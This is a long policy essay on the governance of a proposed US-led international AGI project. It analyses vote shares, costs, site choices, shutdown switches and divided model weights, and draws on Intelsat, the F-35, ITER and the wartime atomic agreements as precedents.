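The United States lost its majority in February 1973, when new rules that the members had agreed in 1971 took effect. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each governor's share of the board's votes at 40%, however much the governor's country used the satellites. The other governors shared any excess equally. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

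The United States even lost the power to block a decision alone. A substantive decision could pass with two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, which the United States could prevent with its 40%. But a decision could also pass with the support of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they had. To be sure of blocking a proposal, the United States therefore needed three other governors to oppose it too.

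### The price of MacAskill's shares

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. He would reserve 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. He would divide half of this equally among them and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, to raise money for successive training runs.

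The table shows what these shares would cost if the project cost $1 trillion, MacAskill's figure for the largest training run by the end of the decade. Under the plan, the reserved shares are a reward for good behaviour, so their owners would presumably get them free. The last column divides their cost among the other owners.

| Holder | Equity | If every share is paid for | If the reserved shares are free |
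|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520bn | $578bn |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | $150bn | $167bn |
| Average for each of the eight | 1.9% | $19bn | $21bn |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | $100bn | Nothing |
| Later buyers | 23% | $230bn | $256bn |

At these prices, the $550 billion that Japan has pledged to invest in American industry would buy 55% of the project, more than the American share. With an average founder's share, Japan would pay $19 billion for less than 2%. The allies could therefore probably afford more equity than the plan offers them. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks, probably correctly, that it would refuse anything less.

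It would be hard to get Congress to approve the American share of the cost. The United States would pay 78% of the founders' total, although it has only about 60% of their combined GDP. MacAskill lists cost-sharing first among the project's attractions for the United States, but the allied founders would save it at most $167 billion, though later buyers might save it more. Intelsat let a private company, COMSAT, raise the money and cast the American votes. Under MacAskill's plan, companies may own shares but not vote them, so the US government would have to pay for its 52% of the shares itself if it wanted the votes.

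MacAskill does not say how the eight allies would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would get about 3.6% and New Zealand about 0.2%. He gives a seat on the project's board to every country with more than 1% of the investment. Under this split, New Zealand would not qualify, and the Netherlands, home of the indispensable ASML, would be on the borderline. The founders would do better to guarantee one another seats regardless of how much each invested.

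### Could the United States reach two thirds alone?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, even if every ally voted against it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need a supermajority, but Forethought's page contains two versions of this rule. In the main text, MacAskill requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

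The draft treaty could leave the allies without a veto, because some shares carry no vote. If voting shares make up less than 78% of the equity, the American 52% stake holds more than two thirds of the votes.

| Which shares can vote | Voting shares, as % of all equity | American share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with countries holding everything | 100 | 52% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 58% |
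| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 78% |

The third row applies on the project's first day, before it has sold any of the 23%, and would apply again if companies bought all of it. The fourth row applies if the reserved shares carry no vote either. This seems likely, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and the reserved shares also go to countries outside the project. Countries would then have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points on sale to keep the United States below two thirds.

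Companies could easily outbid other countries. The five American companies that expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 could buy the whole 23% for about a third of that. They would probably be seeking profit, but other countries could not vote the shares these companies bought.

The draft also makes amending the treaty a major decision, so the United States could rewrite the allies' rights without their consent if it had two thirds of the votes.

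The two thirds in the draft could refer to all equity, including shares that cannot vote. If only the founders' shares voted, a proposal would then need 66.7 of the 67 available points, and almost any founder could block it. Whether the United States controlled everything or the Netherlands could stop a launch by itself could therefore depend on one phrase in the treaty. MacAskill calls his specifics "almost certainly off-base", and a real treaty would have lawyers to catch this kind of problem.

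The founders' test in the main text solves the problem by requiring six of the nine founders to agree. The United States would need five allies, however many shares carried votes. If only founders vote, 93 combinations of five or more allies could pass a proposal with the United States, which is decisive in every one. An ally is decisive only when it is one of exactly five allies in favour, which happens in 35 combinations. Of the 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 decisive positions, the United States holds 93, or 25% of the power, and each ally holds 35, or about 9%. Without the founders' test, the United States would hold all the power.

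Washington might object that New Zealand would count for as much as Japan, and that any four founders could stop a project for which the United States had paid half a trillion dollars. As a compromise based on Intelsat's wording, the treaty could require the American votes plus, say, 8 of the allies' 15 points. Allies that contributed more would then count for more, and the United States could not meet the requirement alone, even if the other shares changed.

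### The F-35 model

Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and a version of the weighted voting used at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and thinks they all risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States couldn't be outvoted on ordinary decisions, because these need only a simple majority and it would hold 52% of the votes. But Belfield may still be right that the United States would prefer to give its allies no votes at all. Belfield cites the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter as a project that allies joined on those terms.

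Lockheed Martin, an American company, won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001. Eight allies became partners in three tiers. Britain, the only first-tier partner, promised about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands, in the second tier, promised about $1 billion and $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey made up the third tier and paid between $100 million and $200 million each. Partners in higher tiers got more access to the technology, better chances for their companies to bid for work, and earlier delivery.

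Belfield gives the initial research and development cost of the F-35 programme as $400 billion and compares this with the price of a frontier computing cluster. That figure appears to be the acquisition cost instead, which includes buying the aircraft. Citizens Against Government Waste's *F-35 Update* puts the total acquisition cost at over $442 billion, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports a newer Pentagon estimate of $536.3 billion for all the planned aircraft. The original development phase cost about $55 billion, and the allies contributed less than a tenth of that.

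The F-35 programme differs from a joint AI project in ways that considerably weaken the comparison. Governments buy F-35s over several decades, own the ones they pay for and can stop ordering more. An AI project has to pay for most of its computers before it has a model to share. The F-35 shows that allies will jointly put a few billion dollars into an American-led programme and then spend much more on a finished product, but not that they would put up hundreds of billions in advance.

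The F-35's record also weakens the case for American management. By 2023 the program was more than a decade late and $183 billion over its original cost estimates, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors. A large upgrade has since run at least five years late. Partners without votes could do little about the costs except buy fewer aircraft. Italy cut its planned order from 131 to 90 and the Netherlands from 85 to 37, though the Netherlands later bought more.

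Partners could also complain or threaten to leave, and Britain did both in 2006. It wanted enough access to the F-35's software to maintain and modify its own aircraft, and the minister in charge of defence procurement warned that Britain might not buy them otherwise. The threat won Britain a promise, announced by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair, that it would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft independently. But the United States kept control of the source code, and in 2009 an American official said that no partner, including Britain, would get it.

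Turkey fared much worse. It planned to buy about 100 F-35s, and its companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft, including sections of the fuselage. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. The United States removed Turkey from the programme after the first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019. Aircraft already built for Turkey stayed in the United States.

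The American concern was serious, and Turkey had received many warnings. An ally in an AI project might well want the power to expel a member that gave the model to Russia. But under an arrangement like the F-35's, Washington could also decide to expel a member whose offence was much less clear. Making parts gave Turkey little protection, because the Pentagon could find other suppliers within a few years. ASML or the Korean memory companies would be much harder to replace, so the Netherlands and South Korea would be safer than Turkey was. Britain and Canada would be less safe, because their main contributions would be money and researchers.

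### Which decisions need an allied veto?

The allies would do better to ask for a veto over a few decisions than over all of them. They are unlikely to get a veto over everything, and a project in which every member could block every decision would probably fail.

In existing international organisations, the strictest voting rules usually concern money, security or changes to the founding treaty, according to Forethought's rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The IMF needs 85% of votes to amend its rules or change members' quotas, and only the United States has enough votes to block these changes alone. At the fusion project ITER, the EU has about 45% of the votes and other members about 10% each, but the budget, new members and amendments need unanimity. So the United States has asked for a veto when it was in the minority,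 and the EU has granted one as the largest partner in a technology project.

The allies should first seek a say over amendments, because if the United States can change the treaty alone, it can take away any other right they have.

The draft treaty lists deploying a model, excluding a would-be member and enforcing the project's agreements as major decisions, but it does not clearly include ending an existing member's access to the finished model. Under a supermajority rule, the default stands unless enough members vote to change it. If deployment needs two thirds of the vote, the model stays in the laboratory until enough members consent. To keep a service running, the allies need access to continue by default unless two thirds vote to end it.

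Even that would not have stopped the order of June 2026, which the US government issued under its export-control law. The United States would also have to promise in the treaty not to apply those controls to members, and pass any legislation needed to make the promise effective.

The allies also have a strong case for a veto over changes to the model's basic rules. MacAskill's draft would let members prohibit a model from being loyal to any single country or person. If the United States could lift that ban alone, the allies might pay for a system that worked against them, and they might not find out for some time. They should also have a veto over releasing the model's weights, since nobody can recall weights once they have been widely downloaded.

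A veto over deployment is harder to judge because it could stop a reckless launch but would also let four governments delay a useful product while they bargained over something else. The EU can already keep a model off its own market under the AI Act. An allied veto would therefore be most useful for dangerous models and military uses, and the allies could give it up for ordinary commercial updates.

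Above all, MacAskill wants the project to be able to slow down or pause. Yet neither of his lists of major decisions includes starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could apparently decide both alone. Requiring a two-thirds vote for a pause would make matters worse, because a minority could keep a dangerous run going. It would make more sense to let any three founders pause a run for a month, and to require the agreement of two thirds of the founders to resume it sooner. A government could abuse this power to extract concessions, which is a reason to limit how often each founder may use it. But a month's delay would usually do less harm than a serious accident. The members would also need a way to enforce such a vote against the country hosting the computers, which MacAskill tries to provide through shutdown switches and divided model weights.

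The United States could keep most of the remaining decisions, including staffing, suppliers, research methods and small purchases. Budgets are less straightforward. Intelsat's members estimated its initial cost at $200 million and agreed to hold a special conference if contributions would exceed $300 million. Members could refuse to pay beyond the original estimate, but their quotas would then shrink. In an AI project whose costs might rise tenfold from one model to the next, a similar rule could soon reduce Canada's vote to almost nothing if it declined to pay more. Smaller allies would need a minimum vote, or a right to keep their founder's veto even if they skipped a round of investment.

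### Should the allies agree to renegotiate later?

Intelsat's founders agreed quickly, partly because they put off the most difficult arguments. The 1964 treaty was explicitly temporary. It required members to consider permanent rules by 1969, with the aim of having them in force by the start of 1970. Making the treaty temporary was largely a concession to Europe. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

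Europe could accept an American majority for a few years because everyone, including the American negotiators, expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They mostly cared about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. They got the design they wanted, a satellite that stays above one point on the Equator and could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations.

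The bargain worked out well for Europe, though not quite for the reason it had expected. The United States gave up its majority while it was still far ahead. The 40% cap took effect in 1973, but the first European communications satellite wasn't launched until 1974, on an American rocket, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The treaty's promise probably helped bring this about, as did the American wish to keep a single global system with many willing members.

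The temporary rules also lasted three years longer than planned. The 1964 treaty kept them in force until permanent rules replaced them, so the United States lost nothing by negotiating slowly.

MacAskill copies the idea in his draft treaty, which is an interim arrangement to be replaced by permanent rules within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the allies might be in a much weaker position. If AGI sharply speeds up research, a country that controls most of the computers and the leading developer could increase its lead every month. The United States might also need Taiwan and South Korea less because it has chip factories of its own. In the invented bargaining example used earlier, the allies received 17.5 out of 100 when the United States could get 70 alone. If the United States could get 90 alone, they would receive 7.5.

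The American lead could also shrink, since open-weight Chinese models are only about three months behind the best public ones. If AI spread as satellite technology did, the allies would benefit from waiting, as Europe did. But they would be taking a much larger risk than Europe took in 1964, when a bad satellite deal meant expensive telephone calls and fewer contracts for European companies. A bad deal on AGI could leave a country permanently dependent.

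Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. That is true of a promise to accept fewer votes. But a country that expected to be stronger by the time talks began would give up little by promising only to hold them, so Washington might readily make that promise.

The allies should therefore ask for the first treaty to set the later terms. For example, it could say that the American vote falls to 40% five years after the project starts unless two thirds of the founders agree to something else. It could also say that no renegotiation may remove a founder's veto or access without that founder's consent. The United States would then have a reason to reach a new agreement on time, because it would otherwise lose its majority.

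## Where would the data centres be, and would an allied veto hold?

Voting rights would protect the allies only while the country hosting the computers respected them. Belfield would put all the project's clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them. MacAskill would put half the computing there and half in other founding countries. He would also give the allies two defences against an American takeover: switches that shut down the data centres, and model weights that no country could unlock alone.

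### Where the computers are now

The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, and its share is growing. It received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022, according to Epoch AI research reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, predicts that the country will have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028 (IANS, *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*, 2026). The United States also dominates the list of more than 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026).

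The allies have very little comparable to this. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon cluster in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia and South Korea, both on MacAskill's list of founders, had no publicly known large cluster in operation.

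An equal split would therefore be a sharp break with the trend. If the project needed five gigawatts, the allies would have to host two and a half, which would cost about $95 billion to build at $38 billion per gigawatt. The draft treaty on Forethought's website may not guarantee them that share. It puts half of the computing on US territory and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is itself a founding member, so the treaty would need to specify "other" founding members to ensure that the second half went to the allies.

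### Would it cost much to build outside the United States?

Splitting a training run between distant sites makes it slower. Each group of chips works on part of the data, then has to wait to combine its adjustments to the model's weights with those of the other groups before continuing. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Methods have improved since then. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and researchers have found ways for distant groups of chips to combine their results hundreds of times less often.

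The project could also avoid the problem by doing each large training run at a single site. Experiments, which use most of a developer's research computing, can run elsewhere, and users' requests can also be handled elsewhere. But the site that trains a model has the newest weights first. MacAskill's rule covers the number of chips but not their use, so the allies could host half of the hardware and none of the important training runs. Alternating the runs between American and allied sites would be fairer. Belfield expects the partners to decide on a new cluster every one or two years, so the allies would not have to wait long for their turn.

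MacAskill prefers American sites partly because electricity is cheaper there and easier to expand. Ease of expansion looks much more important than price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, and put it at about $10 billion in the United States. Doubling the price of electricity there would cost the owner $441 million, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million, because the owner would lose a year of sales when computing is most valuable.

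An American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and those in most of the other countries take two to three years. The commercial penalty for building in an allied country would therefore often be about 5%, which seems small in exchange for a share of physical control. But the model measures only lost revenue, and the delay would matter more to a project trying to stay ahead of China.

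The United Arab Emirates ranks first, followed by the United States, Finland and Canada, and Germany ranks last. Canada is the only other proposed founder in the top five, so a project that chose its allied sites for speed would put many of them in Canada. That would suit the Canadian government, but Canada is unusually exposed to American pressure.

American sites may become harder to find. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. If opposition like this delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind Finland, Canada and India as well as the Emirates. That is probably close to the worst case, because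 the votes apply only to particular towns and the federal government could build on its own land, which is generally exempt from local planning rules. Higher electricity bills may also turn voters in allied countries against data centres.

Fewer sites are easier to secure, since each one needs guards, vetted staff and protected networks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A cluster in South Korea would be within range of North Korean missiles, while one in Canada or New Zealand would be much safer. But if all the data centres were at a single site, one attack could disable them all. And American guards couldn't protect the allies if the American government itself tried to take control.

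Control of a data centre depends on law as much as on physical security. A government can seize a building on its own soil, and American law also applies to American companies abroad. In June 2026 the US export order applied to Anthropic's users everywhere, so an American company running a data centre in Alberta would have to obey the US government as well as Canada's. Sites in allied countries would give the allies real independence only if allied companies ran them. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies fill its orders first. A treaty could exempt the project from that law. It could also bar officials from entering the project's buildings uninvited, as France and Switzerland have agreed to do at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

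### How ITER chose its site

The governments behind ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, spent 18 months arguing over where to put it. Canada, Japan, France and Spain had all offered sites. EU ministers chose the French one, Cadarache, in November 2003 and gave Spain the headquarters of the agency that manages Europe's contribution, as ITER's *28 June 2005* recounts. The Canadian consortium withdrew from the negotiations a month later, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho, in northern Japan.

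China and Russia supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one. One government changing sides could have settled the choice, but the six members wanted a unanimous decision. In November 2004 the EU suggested that it might build the reactor with only China and Russia. This proposal, which ITER's own history calls "Part threat, part actual prospect", helped bring heads of state into the talks.

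The EU and Japan broke the deadlock by working out what a "host" and a "non-host" would each pay and receive. The Parties to the ITER Negotiations (2005) then signed a declaration in Moscow on 28 June that named Europe as the host and Japan as the non-host. Settling the terms before the roles was sensible, because a government that might still end up in either role has a reason to make both acceptable.

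| | EU (host) | Japan (non-host) | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of construction costs | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Other terms | Pays to prepare the site; gives up contracts worth 10% of the total to Japan | Gets 20% of industrial contracts; nominates the director general | None |

The staff shares come from *France Designated as ITER Site* (2005). The EU agreed to pay about $2 billion more than an ordinary member towards a construction budget of roughly $5 billion. According to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005), the EU and Japan would also each spend about $440 million on related research in Japan, and the EU would support a Japanese bid to host the reactor's successor.

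An AI project could copy much of ITER's arrangement. The host would pay a premium for the machines on its soil, and the other members would get more than their share of staff posts, computing time and senior jobs. Neither Belfield nor MacAskill asks the United States to pay extra for hosting. In MacAskill's plan it would pay most of the bill but receive shares in return. The second site promised to Japan has been worth little so far, because the partners are mostly planning their own demonstration plants. A promise of the next AI cluster would be worth more if the members built one every year or two.

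The comparison with ITER has two limits. Hosting ITER brought France contracts and expertise but no power over other countries, whereas the host of an AI project would gain considerable power. Jobs and contracts would be poor compensation for the countries that did not host it. An argument over the site as long as ITER's would also be too expensive for an AI project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model puts the cost of a year and a half's delay to a 100-megawatt data centre at $877 million. At that rate, a five-gigawatt project would lose around $44 billion.

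### Why would the host keep its promise?

Until the project succeeds, the United States needs the allies' money, chips and goodwill. Afterwards it might need them much less, and the finished model would be in its data centres. The political scientist James Fearon called this kind of difficulty a commitment problem in a 1995 article on the causes of war. A state that expects to grow stronger may sincerely promise to share later, but everyone can see that it will have less reason to share once it is stronger.

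In the invented example used earlier, the joint project is worth 100, and the United States gets 82.5 if it keeps the agreement. If it tries to seize the whole project, it gets 100 if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, because it then loses the project and some allied supplies. If *p* is the probability of success, seizure gives the United States more on average than keeping the agreement when 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) is more than 82.5, or when *p* is above about 56%. A safeguard that gave the allies an even chance of stopping a takeover would therefore be enough to deter one.

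If the United States had built more chip factories at home, a failed seizure might still leave it with 75. Seizure would then be worth attempting whenever the chance of success was above 30%. Switches and locks that worked in the project's early years might no longer be good enough, even if nobody had tampered with them.

This calculation leaves out courts, elections, public opinion and the value of being trusted, all of which would restrain an American president to some degree. It also treats a takeover as one dramatic event. The host seems more likely to take over gradually, by classifying a little more information each year, giving its own work priority on the machines and asking for the allies' agreement less often. The United States also has an interest in preventing this, because allies who expect a takeover will contribute less at the start.

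### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The closest precedent is the wartime agreement that gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that a bomb was feasible, and they shared their findings. President Franklin Roosevelt suggested running the work jointly that October, but the British government, confident in its lead, replied slowly and without enthusiasm. By July 1942 the American programme was overtaking the British one. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and recommended a merger while Britain still had something to offer. By then the Americans saw less need for a merger, and in January 1943 they stopped sharing most of their information.

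Churchill got cooperation restarted at Quebec on 19 August 1943, when he and Roosevelt signed a secret agreement. Britain and the United States promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving others information about it. They set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits from atomic energy Britain would receive after the war.

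The allies had a formal role in the Manhattan Project's decisions, although Belfield's claim that they had no part is close to right in practice. Half of the committee's members came from Britain and Canada. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, the British representative formally told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. But the Americans had planned the attack, and Churchill gave his consent apparently without a cabinet discussion. Because he agreed, we don't know what would have happened if he had refused.

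In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, that full atomic cooperation for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which was filed among naval papers. In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a new statement supporting "full and effective" cooperation, but the following April he refused to help Britain build an atomic plant.

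Congress then made most cooperation illegal by passing the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made them less willing to trust allies. The act did not mention Britain, so it treated the country that had helped to build the bomb like any other foreign state, much as the export order of June 2026 did.

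The consent clause survived on paper for another year and a half. When senior senators learned of it in 1947, they were appalled that a foreign government could veto the use of an American weapon, and some threatened to oppose economic aid to Britain. The United States also wanted more uranium from the Belgian Congo, half of which was going to Britain under a wartime arrangement. In January 1948 Britain gave up the clause and let the United States have the Congo's output for two years. In return, the United States gave up the president's control over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy and agreed to exchange information in nine limited areas, which excluded weapons.

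Britain regained full cooperation only after showing that it could build nuclear weapons without American help. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik that October also made Washington keener to share scientific work. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow exchanges of weapons designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two countries signed a new agreement that July, twelve years after the act was passed.

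The United States never openly broke the veto. It asked for consent the one time the clause applied, and later negotiated the clause away when Britain was poor and the American lead was large. A modern treaty would have some advantages over the Quebec Agreement, since Congress would know about it and could vote for it. But a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, so a vote alone would not protect the allies against another McMahon Act.

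By hosting American bombers and missiles, Britain regained some of the control it had given up. American bombers moved to British airfields in 1948, and by January 1952 the two governments had publicly agreed that using those bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. From 1959 Britain also hosted 60 American Thor missiles. Launching one required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys, which made Britain's say harder to ignore. Britain had a say only over weapons on its own territory and could not stop the United States from launching weapons elsewhere.

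### Who should hold the shutdown switches?

MacAskill's switches resemble the Thor keys, except that the leaders of any founding country could use one. The switches are for the American half of the data centres, because the allies can cut off the electricity to those on their own soil. The switches are meant to make a takeover pointless by leaving the host with machines that don't run.

A switch would be harder to defeat if the chips needed continuing permission to run, since the host could block an "off" signal by cutting the cable. Belfield describes a small additional processor on each chip that would slow or stop the chip unless another party regularly renewed a digital certificate. The idea comes from proposals to disable smuggled chips, and Belfield expected it to need more research before manufacturers could build it in. A host that cut the cable would then lose computing power, though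 a broken cable or a software fault could also stop the project by accident.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a five-gigawatt project would lose about $330 million a day while shut down. A founder with its own switch could therefore threaten a shutdown to pressure the others over fishing rights or tariffs. If each of the nine founders had an independent 2% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17%.

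Requiring any three founders to act together would reduce that to less than 0.1%, though the true figure would be higher because allies often quarrel with Washington at the same time. A takeover would still be difficult because the United States would have to persuade or frighten six of its eight partners into not using their switches.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a note to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would make blackmail much less profitable but also weaken the deterrent. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their shares, the eight allies would own 22% in total. At the recent growth rate of world AI computing, the United States could replace those chips in under three months if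 the allies destroyed them. If the allies owned half, replacing them would take about seven months, provided that Taiwan and South Korea kept supplying the parts.

An ally might also not carry out a threat to destroy chips. A Dutch prime minister would have to wreck equipment that Dutch taxpayers had bought, probably on disputed evidence, and then face an angry American president. A switch that suspended work for a few days would be a more credible threat because it would do less damage.

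### How divided weights would work

The switches would be useless if the host could copy the model and run it elsewhere. MacAskill's second safeguard, if technically feasible, is to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that they could be unlocked only if two thirds of the founders (six out of nine) agreed.

A stored file can be encrypted so that several members must combine their shares to recover the key. MacAskill suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The project draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each member one point on it: 10 at *x* = 1, 13 at *x* = 2 and 16 at *x* = 3. Any two points determine the line, and the key is the value of *y* where *x* is zero. One point reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes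 through that point. To require six members, the project would use a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with very large whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

Under the six-of-nine rule, 130 groups of founders could unlock the weights, and 37 of them do not include the United States. Six allies could therefore decrypt the model and run it on the half of the computing outside American territory. The United States would be very unlikely to agree to this, since the same six allies could never win a vote to deploy the model over its opposition.

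| Who must agree to unlock | Can the US act alone? | Can the allies act without it? | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine founders | No | Yes, if six agree | Any four founders |
| The US and any five allies | No | No | The US, or any four allies |
| All nine founders | No | No | Any one founder |

The second rule is easy to implement. The project would split the key into two halves, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the eight allies so that any five could recover it. This looks like the easiest option to negotiate, but the United States could refuse to unlock the model and go back to its own companies, leaving the allies with nothing to run. The allies could ask for an exception that let a neutral trustee hold a copy of the American half and release it if the host seized the project's buildings. The trustee would have to be very well protected.

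### Could a host get around the locks?

Dividing a key protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To train or run a model, the chips need the unencrypted weights, which change at every step of training. The founders could approve the start of a run but not each calculation. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after all parties had approved it. After that, usable weights would be inside the host's building for weeks or months.

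Modern processors can keep data encrypted everywhere except within a protected area of the chip, which stops a dishonest technician from reading the weights out of memory. This encryption offers less protection against someone who can take the machine apart. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory, and showed how to use those keys to undermine Nvidia's equivalent protection. A government with months of access and its own chip laboratories could presumably do much better.

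Another weakness is that Nvidia is an American company. Its chips use digital signatures to prove that they are genuine and unaltered, and these signatures ultimately depend on keys that the company controls. If the US government could order Nvidia to sign a false certificate, the allies' systems might release the weights to a machine that copied them. The allies could reduce this risk by adding a security module of their own design and inspecting chips at the factory in Taiwan, but they would have to start years before they needed the protection.

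An allied veto would quickly fail if the US government managed to copy the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The government could easily find somewhere to run it, because so much compute is in the United States or controlled by American companies. The project could slow copying by limiting the data connection out of the building. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take about three months to transfer. That is a good defence against hackers, but the US government, as host, could enter the building and remove the limit.

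Under MacAskill's proposal, an American company would build the model. Even if the model were perfectly locked, the company's engineers could use what they know to train another one on American machines after a quarrel with the allies. That would take months and a great deal of money, and the allies would notice if they had inspectors inside the data centres. In the scenario that worries MacAskill most, where AI progress becomes extremely fast, a delay of a few months might be enough to deter a takeover. If progress is slower, a determined president could accept the delay.

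The locks would therefore work best alongside computers that the allies physically controlled. If Britain, Canada and the others had a recent copy of the model, the legal right to run it and enough chips at home, they could keep using the current model after an American seizure, though they would lose access to future ones. But keeping copies in more places would give China or a criminal group more opportunities to steal the weights. A compromise would be to store encrypted copies at two or three well-guarded allied sites and unlock them only if the main service stopped for longer than an agreed period.

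The founders would also have to test all this before the first large training run, by actually shutting down the American machines and recovering from the allied copies. Anderson's 1942 advice to Churchill applies to the timing, because the United States might let foreign engineers install the locks while it still needed allied chips and money, but would have much less reason to do so once the model was finished.

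## Would the allies hold together under American dominance?

Most of the safeguards MacAskill proposes need several allies to act together. Under his rule, six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so four allies would have to vote against the United States to stop it from launching a model. The United States could still win the vote without breaking any rule by persuading one of the four to change its vote. An ally deciding whether to join would therefore need to judge how the other allies would behave under American pressure, as well as what the treaty promises.

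### Two theories of unequal alliances

Glenn Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that reducing the risk of abandonment tends to increase the risk of entrapment, and vice versa. A firm promise of support makes a partner less likely to leave, but it can also make the partner more reckless because it knows it has that support. Each ally has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

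Bargaining power depends on which side needs the other more. Before the First World War, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, but strengthened its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. According to Snyder, this was because France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, but needed Britain less than Britain needed France. Snyder also notes that a vague commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally than a firm one does. By that reasoning, Washington has a good motive to leave its promises of AI access vague, even if it has no plan to break them.

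A strong state can depend on weaker ones indirectly. During the Cold War, Western Europe needed American protection, and the United States wanted to provide it in order to contain the Soviet Union. Snyder thought this was a major reason NATO's members could quarrel persistently without the alliance breaking up. By the same argument, the United States wants to keep Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory out of Chinese hands, whatever it thinks of the Dutch and Korean governments. If Snyder's theory holds here, we would expect the allies to complain and bargain, but to give way on most issues and stay in the alliance.

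In *After Victory*, John Ikenberry (2000) puts more weight on institutions. He writes that a state that suddenly gains power, for example by winning a major war, can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or join them in institutions that restrain everyone. After 1945 the United States chose institutions such as NATO, though it tried to keep itself as free as possible. It gave up some immediate advantages in return for an order that other countries would accept and that might last. The weaker states accepted because institutions "limit the returns to power", so losing one dispute did not mean losing everything.

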